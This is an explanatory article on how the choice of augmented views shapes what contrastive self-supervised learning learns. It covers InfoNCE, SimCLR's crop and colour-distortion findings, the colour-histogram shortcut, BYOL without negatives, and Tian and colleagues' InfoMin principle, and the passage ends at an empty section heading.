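# How the choice of augmented views determines what cross-view agreement learns

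## What two views of one input can teach

Learning by agreement trains a neural network without labels. The trainer makes two versions of one input, by altering it or by taking two parts of it, and adjusts the network until its outputs for the two versions match. Since no label specifies the output, the outputs can match only on something that both versions contain. The choice of versions therefore strongly affects what the network learns.

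Learning from agreement between views is older than today's image models. In *A Self-Organizing Neural Network That Discovers Surfaces in Random-Dot Stereograms*, Becker and Hinton (1992) wanted to do without the "external teacher" that supplies the right answer for every input in standard training. They assumed that different parts of what a system perceives have common causes in the world. If two small networks receive related parts of a scene and their outputs agree, the outputs probably reflect the common cause. They tested this on random-dot stereograms, which are pairs of dot pictures, one for each eye. Either picture alone looks like noise. Each dot shifts slightly sideways from one picture to the other, and the size of the shift (the disparity) depends on the depth of a hidden surface at that spot.

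Each small network, or module, received a strip of the left picture and the matching strip of the right one, and output a single number. Its neighbour received the adjacent strips. The dots in adjacent strips differ, but a smooth surface has nearly the same depth in both. A companion paper, *Learning to Make Coherent Predictions in Domains with Discontinuities*, explains that disparity was the only property that stayed constant across each stereo image. The modules learned to detect relative depth accurately, with no built-in information about a third dimension. In a larger version, each module's output had to match a weighted sum of the outputs of its four nearest neighbours. On cubic surfaces the network learned the weights −0.147, 0.675, 0.656 and −0.131. The best possible weights, given noise-free depths, are −0.167, 0.667, 0.667 and −0.167, so the outputs behaved very much like depth.

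Two modules can agree perfectly by always outputting the same constant, and Becker and Hinton report that minimising the squared difference between outputs usually produces this trivial solution. They instead rewarded agreement relative to how much the outputs vary. Later methods add loss terms that keep the representations of different inputs apart.

*Random-dot stereograms (Imax)*, an informal, unreviewed reproduction by cybertronai, reports a small experiment on a simplified, one-dimensional version of the problem. The modules agreed strongly in all five runs, but not always on the same thing. In three runs the outputs mainly followed the signed disparity, in one its absolute size, and in one a mixture of the two. When the two strips shared dots at their border, the modules could agree on those dots without extracting depth. The border dots are a clear example of what researchers now call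 a shortcut, an easy shared cue that satisfies the training objective without the features one wanted.

### Views, encoders and how to test them

A view is an altered or partial version of an input, such as a strip of a stereogram or a crop of a photograph. Image methods usually make views by augmentation, which means applying a random transformation such as cropping, colour change or blur. In *What Makes for Good Views for Contrastive Learning?*, Tian, Sun and colleagues (2020) describe the common method, which draws an image and two independent transformations, then applies each transformation to the image. The two results form a positive pair. An encoder f is a network that turns a view v1 into a list of numbers z1 = f(v1), called its representation, and training makes the representations of a positive pair more similar. A representation is invariant to a transformation if it stays the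 same when that transformation is applied to the input.

Researchers call this kind of training joint embedding when the network never has to reconstruct the input. Van den Oord, Li and Vinyals (2018) point out in *Representation Learning with Contrastive Predictive Coding* that an image may hold thousands of bits, while a label that picks one of 1,024 categories holds 10. Leaving reconstruction out helps because a model that must reproduce every pixel uses most of its capacity on information beyond those 10 bits.

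A downstream task is what a representation is later used for. Representations are usually tested by linear evaluation, which freezes the encoder and trains only a linear classifier on its outputs. This measures how easily a simple classifier can read information from the representation, so it can miss information that is present but harder to extract. Van den Oord and colleagues trained an encoder on 100 hours of speech to distinguish the true continuation of a recording from other slices of sound. A linear classifier on the frozen outputs then identified the correct phone (a unit of speech sound, with 41 classes) 64.6% of the time. Adding one hidden layer to the classifier raised accuracy to 72.5%, close to the 74.6% of a network with the same architecture trained with labels from the start.

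The same speech experiments show how much the choice of views matters. The views were a stretch of sound and the slices that followed it, in steps of 10 milliseconds. An encoder trained to predict twelve steps ahead gave the 64.6%, while one trained to predict only two steps ahead gave 28.5%, barely better than an untrained network at 27.6%. Neighbouring slices of a waveform resemble each other in fine local detail, so an encoder can match them without representing phones. Near and distant slices both carry the speaker's voice, and a linear classifier on the twelve-step encoder identified the right speaker out of 251 in 97.4% of cases.

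### The InfoNCE loss and its ceiling

Mutual information puts a number on what two views share. Written I(a;b), it is the average, over all the values that a and b take together, of

log [ p(a|b) / p(a) ]

With base-2 logarithms, the unit is the bit. If a is a fair coin toss and b is a copy of it, then p(a|b) is 1 and p(a) is ½, so I(a;b) is 1 bit. If a and b are independent, I(a;b) is 0.

Nobody can write down these probabilities for photographs or speech. Van den Oord and colleagues replaced them with a guessing game, and their loss, InfoNCE, is the best-known contrastive loss. Take a view v1, its true partner v2, and K − 1 views of other inputs, which makes K candidates. A score function, usually built on the encoders' outputs, assigns each candidate a positive number: s₁ for the true partner, s₂ to s_K for the others. The loss is the average of

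−log [ s₁ / (s₁ + s₂ + … + s_K) ]

This is the ordinary classification loss for picking out the true partner. The best possible score is proportional to p(v2|v1)/p(v2), the factor by which v1 raises the probability of a candidate. That ratio also appears inside the formula for mutual information, and the two quantities are connected by a bound:

I(v1;v2) ≥ log K − loss

The original derivation relied on an approximation. *On Variational Bounds of Mutual Information* (Poole, Ozair and colleagues, 2019) gave the first proof without it.

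If the encoder outputs a constant, all K scores are equal, the fraction is 1/K, the loss is log K, and the right-hand side of the bound is zero. InfoNCE therefore does not reward the constant solution. *Improving Transformation Invariance in Contrastive Representation Learning* (2020) describes the loss as encouraging views of one input to have tightly clustered representations while representations as a whole spread out.

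The value of log K − loss also has an upper limit of log K. The true partner's score appears in both the numerator and the denominator, where it is added to other positive numbers, so the fraction can never exceed 1 and the loss can never fall below zero. This limit holds for any score function, and it makes intuitive sense because a correct pick from K candidates provides at most log K bits of information. With 256 candidates, the limit is 8 bits. Certifying that two views share 20 bits would require more than a million candidates.

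Ryu, Yeddanapudi and colleagues (2025), in *Contrastive Predictive Coding Done Right for Mutual Information Estimation*, argue that InfoNCE should not be used to estimate mutual information, because it measures a different quantity that stays below the mutual information at every finite K. Their corrected version adds a class to the guessing game for the case in which no candidate is the true partner. It estimated mutual information far more accurately but did not improve downstream performance. This counts against the view, common around 2019 and 2020, that contrastive learning works because it maximises mutual information. Mutual information still limits what agreement can teach, but it does not predict how useful the result will be.

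### Sufficient and minimal encoders

The encoder receives v1 and nothing else. Anything that z1 carries about v2 must therefore have come through v1, which gives

I(f(v1);v2) ≤ I(v1;v2)

Information theorists call this the data processing inequality. It holds regardless of the network's size or the length of training. Two-view methods therefore depend on the wanted factor being in the information the views share, as Shidani, Hjelm and colleagues (2024) observe in *Poly-View Contrastive Learning*.

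The inequality limits how much information z1 carries about v2, but not what else z1 carries about v1. Tian and colleagues define two terms that separate these quantities. An encoder f is sufficient if it keeps all the information v1 has about v2, so that I(f(v1);v2) = I(v1;v2). A sufficient encoder is minimal if no other sufficient encoder has a smaller I(f(v1);v1), the information it keeps about v1.

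An encoder that copies its input is sufficient, so sufficiency alone does not show that training on agreement discards what the views do not share. That also requires the encoder to be minimal. Tian and colleagues assume minimality in their analysis and do not derive it from the loss. The bound above does not guarantee it either, because it has no term that penalizes surplus information, and a flexible enough score function can ignore the surplus. An ideal minimal encoder keeps only what the two views share, but in practice the backbone, the part of the network that practitioners keep after training, holds more.

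### An image of shape, colour and background

Suppose an image consists of three independent properties, each with equally likely values: one of 2 shapes (1 bit), one of 8 colours (3 bits) and one of 16 backgrounds (4 bits). There are 256 possible images, so each carries 8 bits.

Suppose first that the two views are identical. They share all 8 bits, so every sufficient encoder must keep all three properties. InfoNCE would still underestimate the shared information. Its ceiling with 256 candidates is exactly 8 bits, but the best attainable value is a little over 7 bits, because some of the other 255 candidates will by chance be the same image as the true partner, and no score function can tell duplicates apart.

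If the trainer redraws the colour at random in one view and leaves shape and background alone, knowing the colour of v1 no longer helps to predict anything in v2. The shared information falls to 1 + 4 = 5 bits, and a minimal encoder keeps shape and background but no information about colour. An encoder that copies v1 still carries all 8 bits and is still sufficient. The table gives the best accuracy any classifier could reach from each representation.

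| Views | Encoder | Bits shared by the views | Bits kept of v1 | Name the shape | Name the colour | Name the background |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identical | Minimal | 8 | 8 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Colour redrawn in one | Minimal | 5 | 5 | 100% | 12.5% (chance) | 100% |
| Colour redrawn in one | Copies the view | 5 | 8 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

In the second row, the augmentation gives all eight colours the same representation, so no amount of labelled data makes it possible to name colours from that representation. The augmentation does not harm the other two tasks.

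On these figures, no task loses anything when the views are identical, but the definitions only count bits and don't measure how the encoder arranges them. With identical views, an encoder that numbers the 256 images in random order is therefore as ideal as any other. A classifier learning shapes from those numbers can't generalise from one image to another, so it needs a labelled example of nearly every image. With colour redrawn, a minimal encoder gives all eight colours of the same scene a single number, so 32 labelled examples can cover every image. Redrawing the background as well would reduce this to two, but the encoder would lose the information needed for the background task. A designer with one task in mind would look for the sweet spot at which the views share only what that task needs.

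*On Mutual Information in Contrastive Learning for Visual Representations* (2020) proves the same point for instance discrimination, a contrastive method that trains a network to tell every image in a dataset from every other. Without augmentation, shuffling which image gets which representation leaves the ideal objective unchanged. In trained networks, the architecture and training procedure make some arrangements more likely than others. The paper also trained networks without augmentations on ImageNet and CIFAR10, and tested them by giving each test image the label of its nearest neighbour in the training set. The representations were much worse than those learned with the full set of augmentations, though still better than trivial.

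## SimCLR: why augmentations must be combined

Photographs contain shortcuts much like the shared border dots in the stereograms, and researchers found several of them before 2020. In *Unsupervised Visual Representation Learning by Context Prediction*, Doersch, Gupta and Efros (2015) cut two neighbouring patches from a photograph and trained a network to predict which of eight positions the second occupied relative to the first. They argued that doing this well requires recognising objects and their parts. The network could more easily match edges and textures that continue from one patch into the next, so they left a 48-pixel gap between the 96-pixel-wide patches. Long lines can still cross a gap, so they also shifted each patch randomly by up to 7 pixels.

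The network nevertheless learned to use a flaw in camera lenses called chromatic aberration. A lens focuses different wavelengths slightly differently, and in some cameras this shrinks one colour channel, usually green, towards the centre of the picture. This creates green and magenta fringes that depend on where in the frame a patch lies. A network can therefore solve the task by locating both patches in the frame, without recognising anything in them. Doersch and colleagues noticed the problem when they looked up which patches had similar representations and found that some came from the same spot in different photographs, whatever the photographs showed.

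To confirm this, they trained a network to predict the absolute coordinates of single patches. On the tenth of images where it did best, its error was 0.255, against 0.371 for always guessing the centre. After the researchers removed colour differences along the green–magenta axis, the error on the best tenth rose to 0.321. Selecting the best tenth understates the network's overall error, but the selection was the same with and without the colour removal. Replacing two of a patch's three colour channels with noise worked about as well as this removal in the patch-position task.

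Later work refined these remedies. *Improvements to context based self-supervised learning* (2017) blurred only the colour, not the brightness, which weakens the fringes but keeps part of the colour pattern. *Automatic Shortcut Removal for Self-Supervised Representation Learning* (2020) trained a second network, called a lens, to alter images to make the training task harder. On the patch-position task, the lens mostly altered colour fringes at high-contrast edges. On a jigsaw task, it made diffuse colour changes towards the image borders, which suggests that matching colours across the edges of the pieces is a major shortcut in that task.

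Overall colour can be a shortcut too. Bojanowski and Joulin (2017), in *Unsupervised Learning by Predicting Noise*, assigned every image a random target vector and trained a network to output it. During training they repeatedly swapped targets between images to find better matches. A network can do well at this by grouping images by colour, so they replaced the colour images with greyscale gradients, which record how brightness changes from pixel to pixel. They report that this helped greatly, but give no figures for unsupervised training with colour. When they made the same change to a network trained with labels, its accuracy on ImageNet, a collection of about 1.3 million photographs in 1,000 categories, fell only from 59.7% to 57.4%.

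*Unsupervised Pre-Training of Image Features on Non-Curated Data* (2019) shows a network grouping images by colour. Its method clusters images using the network's own features, then trains the network to predict each image's cluster. On raw colour images, many clusters contained images of nearly uniform colour. These clusters are balanced in size and easy to predict, so they satisfy the training objective.

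### How SimCLR works

These researchers treated shortcuts as defects to patch one at a time. Chen, Kornblith and colleagues (2020) instead compared augmentations systematically in *A Simple Framework for Contrastive Learning of Visual Representations*. Their method, SimCLR, appeared in February 2020 and was built almost entirely from existing parts.

1. Take a batch of N photographs and make two views of each with independently drawn random transformations. A transformation crops a region covering between 8% and 100% of the picture and resizes it to 224 × 224 pixels. It flips the result half of the time, distorts its colours, and blurs it half of the time. The colour distortion randomly changes brightness, contrast, saturation and hue in 80% of views, and turns 20% of views grey.
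2. Pass each view through the encoder f. The default is ResNet-50, a standard image network with 50 layers, and its output h is a list of 2,048 numbers.
3. Pass h through the projection head g, a small network with one hidden layer, to get a shorter list z = g(h) of 128 numbers.
4. Compute the InfoNCE loss on z and adjust both f and g to reduce it.
5. After training, discard g and use h as the representation.

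The score of two views i and j is

exp( sim(zᵢ, zⱼ) / τ )

where sim is the cosine similarity, which is 1 when the two lists point in the same direction and −1 when they point in opposite ones. The temperature τ is a constant that sets how strongly the loss concentrates on the most similar wrong candidates. SimCLR takes those wrong candidates, usually called negatives, from the rest of the batch. With the default batch of 4,096 photographs, each view has one true partner and 8,190 negatives, so the ceiling from the previous section is just under 13 bits.

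Earlier contrastive methods often used the network's architecture to define the views, for example by limiting how much of the image each part of the network received. Random cropping makes this unnecessary. One crop may lie inside the other, so that the network must match a detail to the whole scene, or the two may lie side by side. The encoder can then be any standard network, and changing the training task only requires changing the augmentations.

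One shortcut in SimCLR came from how the network rescales its internal values, rather than from the content of the views. ResNets usually do this using averages over the images that one processor handles together. Both views of a photograph go to the same processor, so these averages leak information about which views belong together. The network can use this information to improve its matching without learning better representations of images. Chen and colleagues prevented this by averaging over all processors.

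After SimCLR trained a ResNet-50 for 1,000 epochs (passes through the training images), a linear classifier on the network's features reached 69.3% accuracy on ImageNet. The best earlier result the paper lists for that network was 63.8%. A version four times as wide reached 76.5%, about the same as a normal-width ResNet-50 trained with labels. Most of the paper's augmentation experiments ran for only 100 epochs, after which the default setting reaches 64.5%.

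### Single transformations and pairs

Chen and colleagues tested transformations one at a time and in pairs, and arranged the results in a grid. The transformations included cropping, rotation, cutout (which blanks out a patch of the image), colour distortion, blur and Sobel filtering (which keeps only edges). ImageNet photographs differ in size, so the trainer has to crop and resize them, which makes it hard to study other transformations without cropping. They therefore randomly cropped every image first, then applied the transformation or pair under test to one branch and left the other with only the crop. They acknowledge that transforming only one branch lowers accuracy, but expect the comparison between transformations to hold.

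No single transformation produced good representations, even though the network could identify the positive pairs almost perfectly. Combining two transformations left the views with less mutual information, which made matching harder, and the representations became much better. Random cropping combined with colour distortion did especially well. Cui, Wen and Wang (2025), in *An Augmentation-Aware Theory for Self-Supervised Contrastive Learning*, quote 56.3% from the grid for this pair and 18.8% for colour distortion alone.

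A harder matching task does not always produce a better representation. In another experiment, Chen and colleagues varied only the temperature, τ. When τ rose from 0.05 to 0.1, the network's accuracy at picking the right partner fell slightly, from 90.5% to 87.8%, but linear evaluation accuracy rose from 59.7% to 64.4%. At τ = 1, matching accuracy fell to 59.1% and linear evaluation accuracy to 58.0%. Neither high nor low matching accuracy reliably indicates a good representation, so a designer has to consider which cues the views leave available.

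### The colour-histogram shortcut

Chen and colleagues argue that cropping works well with colour distortion because the distortion removes a shortcut. Most crops of one photograph have a similar mix of colours. Crops of a beach photograph, for example, are full of blue and pale yellow, while crops of a forest photograph are full of green. A colour histogram, which counts how many pixels have each intensity, may therefore be enough to identify the photograph without information about its content. Doersch and colleagues had recognised this problem in 2015, when they rejected the task of spotting a patch from a different photograph because colour statistics and lighting would reveal the answer.

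A rough calculation shows that the shortcut needs little colour information. Picking one partner out of 8,191 candidates takes at most 13 bits. If a network reads the average red, green and blue of a crop, each to one of 32 levels, there are 32,768 combinations, or 15 bits. Real photographs provide fewer than 15 bits because the three channels tend to rise and fall together and some combinations are rare, but a full colour histogram contains much more information than three averages.

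Colour distortion changes the two views independently, so the histogram of one becomes a much worse guide to the histogram of the other. The network then has to find something else that the crops share. Similar reasoning probably explains why colour distortion fails on its own. Without a difference in cropping, every edge stays at the same position in both views, and the network can match outlines point by point. Cropping removes that cue but leaves the colours, so a designer needs both augmentations.

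Chen and colleagues present the histogram explanation as a conjecture, claiming only that networks "may exploit this shortcut". In support, they plot the histograms of several crops from two photographs. Crops of the same photograph have similar histograms, and the two photographs are easy to tell apart by their histograms. This is good evidence that the shortcut is available, but weaker evidence that trained networks rely on it.

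### Colour strength with and without labels

If colour is the problem, stronger colour distortion should help. Chen and colleagues varied its strength and trained two ResNet-50 networks at each setting, one with SimCLR and one with labels. The table gives their ImageNet accuracy.

| Augmentation | SimCLR | Supervised |
|---|---|---|
| Crop, colour strength 1/8 | 59.6% | 77.0% |
| Crop, colour strength 1/4 | 61.0% | 76.7% |
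| Crop, colour strength 1/2 | 62.6% | 76.5% |
| Crop, colour strength 1 | 63.2% | 75.7% |
| Crop, colour strength 1, blur | 64.5% | 75.4% |
| AutoAugment | 61.1% | 77.1% |

SimCLR improved at every step, while the supervised network got slightly worse. We would expect this if colour were a shortcut for SimCLR. A supervised network has to output the category, which the colours of one particular photograph don't determine. Its labels already push it towards information about categories, so it depends less on augmentation. In SimCLR, only the views make colour a worse cue than shape.

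AutoAugment, a set of augmentations found by searching for what works best in supervised learning, gave the highest supervised accuracy of the augmentations compared. But SimCLR performed worse with AutoAugment than with simple cropping and strong colour distortion. Supervised accuracy is therefore an unreliable guide for choosing contrastive views.

According to the appendix, the supervised networks in the table trained for 90 epochs, and strong augmentation slows training. After 500 epochs, colour distortion no longer lowered accuracy. A supervised ResNet-50 reached 76.2% with crops, 76.5% with colour distortion added and 76.7% with blur as well. It is safer to conclude that strong colour distortion does little for supervised training than that it does harm.

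The strength setting scales only the changes in brightness, contrast, saturation and hue. The published code turns a fifth of views grey at every strength, so even the run at strength 1/8 includes substantial colour augmentation. The table therefore understates how much colour distortion contributes, and measuring the full effect requires a run without any colour distortion.

### What the projection head discards

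SimCLR applies its loss to z but keeps h, which scored more than 10 percentage points higher than z in linear evaluation. Training with a projection head also improved h by more than 10 points over training without one, and a head with a hidden layer beat a linear head by about 3 points.

The contrastive loss is lower when z is the same for both views, so z should lose whatever the augmentations change, including things like colour and orientation that a downstream task may need. Chen and colleagues conjecture that the head g can remove this information, which the encoder would otherwise have to discard, so that h can retain it.

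They tested this by training small classifiers to recognise which transformation a view had undergone, once from h and once from g(h). For this experiment they made both vectors 2,048 numbers long, so that a difference in size could not explain the result. They also added rotation, random noise and Sobel filtering to the training augmentations, because the default set contains none of them.

| What the classifier had to recognise | Guessing | From h | From g(h) |
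|---|---|---|---|
| Colour or greyscale | 80% | 99.3% | 97.4% |
| Which of four rotations | 25% | 67.6% | 25.6% |
| Original or with added noise | 50% | 99.5% | 59.6% |
| Original or Sobel-filtered | 50% | 96.6% | 56.3% |

Rotation fits the conjecture best. A classifier can still identify the rotation from the backbone's output about two thirds of the time, but with the head's output, g(h), it does barely better than guessing. Noise and Sobel filtering follow the same pattern, though g(h) retains a little information about both.

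The first row is different because the classifier recognised greyscale views from g(h) with 97.4% accuracy. A grey view's partner is often in colour, so a perfectly invariant z would not reveal whether a view was grey. One possible reason for the high accuracy is that a small, consistent difference in z is enough for a classifier but hardly changes the cosine similarity, so the loss does little to remove it. The row also tests only whether a classifier can tell grey views from coloured ones, not how well either layer preserves particular colours.

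Chen and colleagues also measured the eigenvalues of a linear head, which is a single matrix, and found that only a few were large. This suggests how h can hold information that the loss ignores. Such a matrix shrinks most directions in h almost to zero, so whatever the encoder stores in those directions has little influence on z, and therefore on the loss.

The claim that only shared information survives is therefore closest to true at z, where the loss applies, and even there it has exceptions. Linear evaluation normally tests h, the representation from which z is computed, so a model can score well on a task that depends on colour or orientation even though its training objective rewards discarding both.

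### Training without negatives

The histogram shortcut depends on an objective that the network can satisfy by telling photographs apart. *Bootstrap Your Own Latent* (Grill, Strub and colleagues, 2020) removed that objective. Its method, BYOL, trains an online network to predict, from one view of a photograph, a target network's output for the other view. The target network's weights are a slowly moving average of the online network's. BYOL has no negatives, since it never compares a view with views of other photographs. A constant output would still satisfy the loss perfectly, but the network did not learn one in the paper's experiments.

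Grill and colleagues then removed augmentations from BYOL and from their reproduction of SimCLR, and trained each version for 300 epochs. The table shows the linear evaluation results on ImageNet.

| Augmentations | SimCLR | BYOL |
|---|---|---|
| Full set | 67.9% | 72.5% |
| Full set without colour distortion | 45.7% | 63.4% |
| Crop and colour distortion only | 64.2% | 70.7% |
| Crop only | 40.3% | 59.4% |

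Without colour distortion, SimCLR lost 22.2 points and BYOL 9.1. With crops alone, SimCLR lost 27.6 and BYOL 13.1. The colour-strength experiment did not include these runs, which show that colour distortion improves SimCLR by far more than the 3.6 points between strength 1/8 and strength 1.

The explanation in "Bootstrap Your Own Latent" (BYOL) starts from the histogram conjecture. Once colour is enough to identify the matching view, a contrastive loss does little to make the network represent anything else, so one shared feature can displace the others. BYOL's online network has to predict the target network's whole output. If that output contains some information about shape, predicting the colours correctly still leaves an error, and training pushes the online network to represent shape as well. The target network then slowly incorporates the improvement.

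This requires the target to contain some information about shape at the start, and another of their experiments makes that plausible. A network with random weights scored 1.4% in linear evaluation, while a second network trained to predict its outputs scored 18.8%. Even a random network's output evidently depends on more than the image's colours.

The BYOL results only partly support this account. Adding colour distortion to cropping recovered 23.9 of the 27.6 points that SimCLR had lost with cropping alone, and 11.3 of the 13.1 that BYOL had lost, or about 87% and 86%. Colour distortion is therefore the main missing augmentation in BYOL too, and doing without negatives roughly halves the loss. Grill and colleagues write only that they "suspect" the absence of negatives is a leading reason for BYOL's robustness.

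Two later methods make negatives a less convincing explanation. *Barlow Twins* (2021) also avoids comparing pairs of photographs. Its loss, computed across a whole batch, pushes each number in the output to agree between the two views and pushes different numbers to be uncorrelated, so that they do not repeat each other. If negatives were the whole problem, it should tolerate the loss of augmentations about as well as BYOL, but the paper reports that it is sensitive like SimCLR. *TiCo* (2022), whose loss also uses correlations between output numbers, lost only 11.3 points with crops alone, slightly less than BYOL. Methods without negatives can therefore be either sensitive or robust to the loss of augmentations, and some other property of BYOL, perhaps its moving target, must account for part of the difference.

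Grill and colleagues also built a version of BYOL with negatives added, which matched the original on the full set of augmentations when its temperature was properly tuned. Training that version on crops alone would separate the effect of negatives from that of the target network much more cleanly than comparing BYOL with SimCLR does.

*Barlow Twins* also points out that sensitivity to augmentations can be an advantage, because it gives the designer more control over what the network learns. BYOL's invariances seem to depend surprisingly little on the particular distortions, so choosing the views is a less precise way to choose its features.

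### Later evidence on combining crops and colour

Later experiments also show that SimCLR needs a combination of augmentations. *Enhancing Contrastive Learning with Efficient Combinatorial Positive Pairing* (2024) repeated the test on ImageNet-100, a 100-category subset of ImageNet. Accuracy was 78.66% with the full set of augmentations, 50.10% with crops alone, and 40.56% with everything except crops. On CIFAR-10, a set of very small images in ten categories, the corresponding figures were 89.88%, 74.23% and 67.10%. On both datasets, cropping was the most important single augmentation, but on its own it fell far short of the full set.

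It is harder to show that colour histograms are the reason crops alone don't suffice. To test this directly, researchers could give every crop the same histogram without changing shapes or layout, then check whether crops are enough. They could also check whether a SimCLR network trained only on crops tends to confuse photographs with similar histograms. Several later results provide less direct evidence.

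*Towards Efficient and Effective Self-Supervised Learning of Visual Representations* (2022) trained BYOL on CIFAR-10 with and without random colour changes. Leaving them out lowered accuracy by 3.4 points, but by only 0.61 points when the network also had to predict how far an image had been rotated. Rotating an image does not change its colour histogram, so the network must represent something else to predict the rotation. The shortcut explanation predicts this result, but BYOL does not use negatives, and the result would also fit other accounts in which an extra task enriches the features.

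*Self-Supervised Learning with a Multi-Task Latent Space Objective* (2026) trained BYOL on ImageNet with cutout as the only augmentation. Outside the blanked-out patch, the two views then share their colours and the position of every edge. Despite these easy cues, linear evaluation gave 46.8%. Crops alone gave 55.3%, while flips, colour changes and blur together, without cropping or cutout, gave only 33.8%. A simple shortcut explanation fits these results less well, since hiding part of the image seems, at least in BYOL, to teach something useful even when the shortcuts remain.

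Cui and colleagues offer a theoretical explanation of why colour distortion helps that doesn't rely on a shortcut. They derive an upper bound on the error of a simple downstream classifier, and two of its terms depend on the augmentations. The first is the smallest distance between augmented versions of different images in the same category, and the second is the largest distance between augmented versions of one image. Stronger colour distortion shrinks the first, because a red car and a blue car can end up looking alike, but enlarges the second. On this account, colour distortion helps by bringing members of a category together, until it is so strong that views of one image drift too far apart. The rising SimCLR column in the colour-strength table fits both this explanation and the shortcut explanation, and both could be true.

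The standard augmentations target the shortcuts in ordinary photographs, but other images may contain different ones. *CytoNet* (2025) trained SimCLR on microscope images of human brain tissue, where the goal was to recognise areas of the cortex by the arrangement of their cells. For four randomly chosen patches, the paper shows the images with the most similar representations. These mostly resembled the patch in tissue shape and blood vessel pattern, and often came from a different area of the brain. SimCLR's usual augmentations had left these cues in both views, though four examples are too few to show how common the problem is.

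## The InfoMin principle and the sweet spot of shared information

Chen and colleagues found SimCLR's augmentations by comparing many combinations. In May 2020, Tian and colleagues proposed a general rule for choosing views. Under their InfoMin principle, good views share all the information the downstream task needs and as little else as possible. The name plays on InfoMax, an older principle that a representation should capture as much information about its input as possible.

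### The proposition and its proof

Let x be an image and y the label that a downstream task asks for. The InfoMin proposition assumes encoders that are sufficient and minimal, as defined earlier. For such encoders, the best views for the task are those that

minimise I(v1;v2), subject to I(v1;y) = I(v2;y) = I(x;y)

The constraint means that each view, taken alone, must carry all the information about the label that the whole image carries.

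The proof finds the smallest amount of information that such views can share. Given v1, the other view adds nothing about the label, because v1 already carries everything the image has to offer on it. The chain rule, which splits mutual information into parts, then gives

I(v1;v2) = I(v2;y) + I(v1;v2|y)

The last term is the information the views still share once the label is known. It can't be negative, and I(v2;y) equals I(x;y) by the constraint, so the views share at least I(x;y) bits, and exactly that many when the last term is zero. If the task is to recognise dogs, two photographs of different dogs in unrelated places come close to this minimum. When the last term is zero, the views share only the label information, so a sufficient encoder has to keep it and a minimal one keeps only that.

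The proposition describes the best views but not how to make them. For example, replacing both views with the label would satisfy it perfectly, but that requires having already solved the task.

### Three regimes for one task

Tian and colleagues distinguish three regimes, according to whether the views share less information than I(x;y), the same amount, or more. In the earlier example, each image had one of 2 shapes (1 bit), one of 8 colours (3 bits) and one of 16 backgrounds (4 bits). If the task is to name the shape, I(x;y) is 1 bit. The table is for a minimal encoder, and its last column gives the number of labelled examples that is certain to cover every image.

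| Redrawn in one view | Bits shared | Regime | Best accuracy on shape | Labelled examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 8 | Excess noise | 100% | 256 |
| Colour | 5 | Excess noise | 100% | 32 |
| Colour and background | 1 | Sweet spot | 100% | 2 |
| Colour, background and shape | 0 | Missing information | 50% (chance) | None suffice |

Excess information can raise the number of labels a classifier needs. When labels are limited, accuracy should therefore rise as the views share less information, peak at the sweet spot, and then fall. Tian and colleagues call this curve a reverse U.

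The curve is only an upper limit, because views can share a lot of information that is irrelevant to the task. If the trainer redraws only the shape, the views share 7 bits, but a shape classifier does no better than chance.

The boundary below the sweet spot is also less sharp than the definition suggests. Suppose the trainer redraws colour and background in every pair, but shape in only half of them. The two shapes then match three quarters of the time, and the views share about 0.19 bits, far less than the 1 bit the task needs. Yet the shape of v1 still helps to predict v2, so a sufficient encoder must keep it, and a classifier can still identify every shape. With enough data, an encoder can learn a whole feature from views that match on it only some of the time.

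The sweet spot also depends on the task, so a designer who doesn't know the task can't find it. For naming backgrounds, it is 4 bits of shared information. Views that serve both tasks must share at least 5 bits, more than either task needs alone.

### Patches, colour channels and augmentation strength

Tian and colleagues could not compute mutual information for real images, so they used InfoNCE's lower bound, log K − loss, instead. This bound depends on the network as well as the views, so they changed only the views within each comparison.

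In one experiment, the two views were 64 × 64 patches of the same photograph, with the second shifted by d pixels both horizontally and vertically. The distance d ranged from 64, where the patches touch at a corner, to 384. The photographs were high-resolution, because in a small picture two distant patches would always lie near the edges. A small version of AlexNet, an early image network, was trained for 3,000 epochs at each distance. As d grew, the estimated shared information fell. Linear evaluation accuracy on CIFAR-10 and STL-10 (another set of small photographs in ten categories) rose until d reached 128 and then declined.

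*Understanding View Selection for Contrastive Learning* (Tian and Sun, 2020) illustrates the curve with a photograph of a panda. When patches share too much, a model can match them by low-level colour and texture. At the sweet spot, the patches show different parts of the panda. Beyond it, they contain too little for the model to tell that they come from the same picture.

Another experiment divided an image's colour channels between the views. One split put red in the first view and green and blue in the second. Another used YDbDr, which separates brightness from two colour channels. Across several colour spaces, the less information the views were estimated to share, the better the network classified STL-10 images and segmented indoor scenes. None of these ready-made colour spaces went past the peak, so the experiment shows only half of the reverse U.

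An experiment in the appendix fits the principle less neatly. Tian and colleagues blurred each image to make one view and used the detail that the blur removed as the other. The estimated shared information was highest at a blur width of 0.7. As the width increased from there, the estimate fell, while accuracy rose to a peak at 1.0 and then fell. As the width decreased from 0.7, both fell. Two pairs of views can therefore have the same estimated amount of shared information but produce different accuracy. Tian and colleagues acknowledge that it also matters which information the views share.

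They then varied the strength of two standard augmentations on ImageNet, training for 100 epochs at each setting.

- **Cropping.** They varied the smallest fraction of the picture that a crop may cover. Accuracy peaked at 0.2. The usual value in supervised training, 0.08, which SimCLR also uses, cost more than 1 point with a nonlinear projection head.
- **Colour distortion.** They raised the strength from 0.125 to 2.5, and accuracy peaked around 1.0, SimCLR's own setting. The SimCLR table in the previous section stops at 1, so it shows only the rise.

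Finally, they combined cropping, colour distortion and blur with RandAugment, which applies randomly chosen distortions from a fixed list, and a jigsaw branch, which shuffles pieces of the image. The table compares this set, InfoMin Aug, with SimCLR and with MoCo v2, another contrastive method. All use a ResNet-50 and a nonlinear projection head.

| Method | Epochs | ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|---|
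| SimCLR | 1,000 | 69.3% |
| MoCo v2 | 200 | 67.5% |
| MoCo v2 | 800 | 71.1% |
| InfoMin Aug | 100 | 67.4% |
| InfoMin Aug | 200 | 70.1% |
| InfoMin Aug | 800 | 73.0% |

The lead over SimCLR is 3.7 points, with fewer epochs of training. MoCo v2 is a closer comparison because the training lengths match, and the lead over it is 2.6 points after 200 epochs and 1.9 after 800. Some of the gains during development came from changes other than the views. In 100-epoch runs, the jigsaw branch raised accuracy from 63.6% to 65.9%, and replacing a linear projection head with a nonlinear one raised it to 67.3%.

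InfoMin Aug is weak evidence for a sweet spot, because accuracy kept improving as Tian and colleagues strengthened the augmentations step by step. They write that the combination of RandAugment, colour distortion and blur had not yet reached the peak. The result shows that stronger augmentation than SimCLR's can help, but not that a designer can use the principle to decide when to stop strengthening it.

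### When one shared factor hides another

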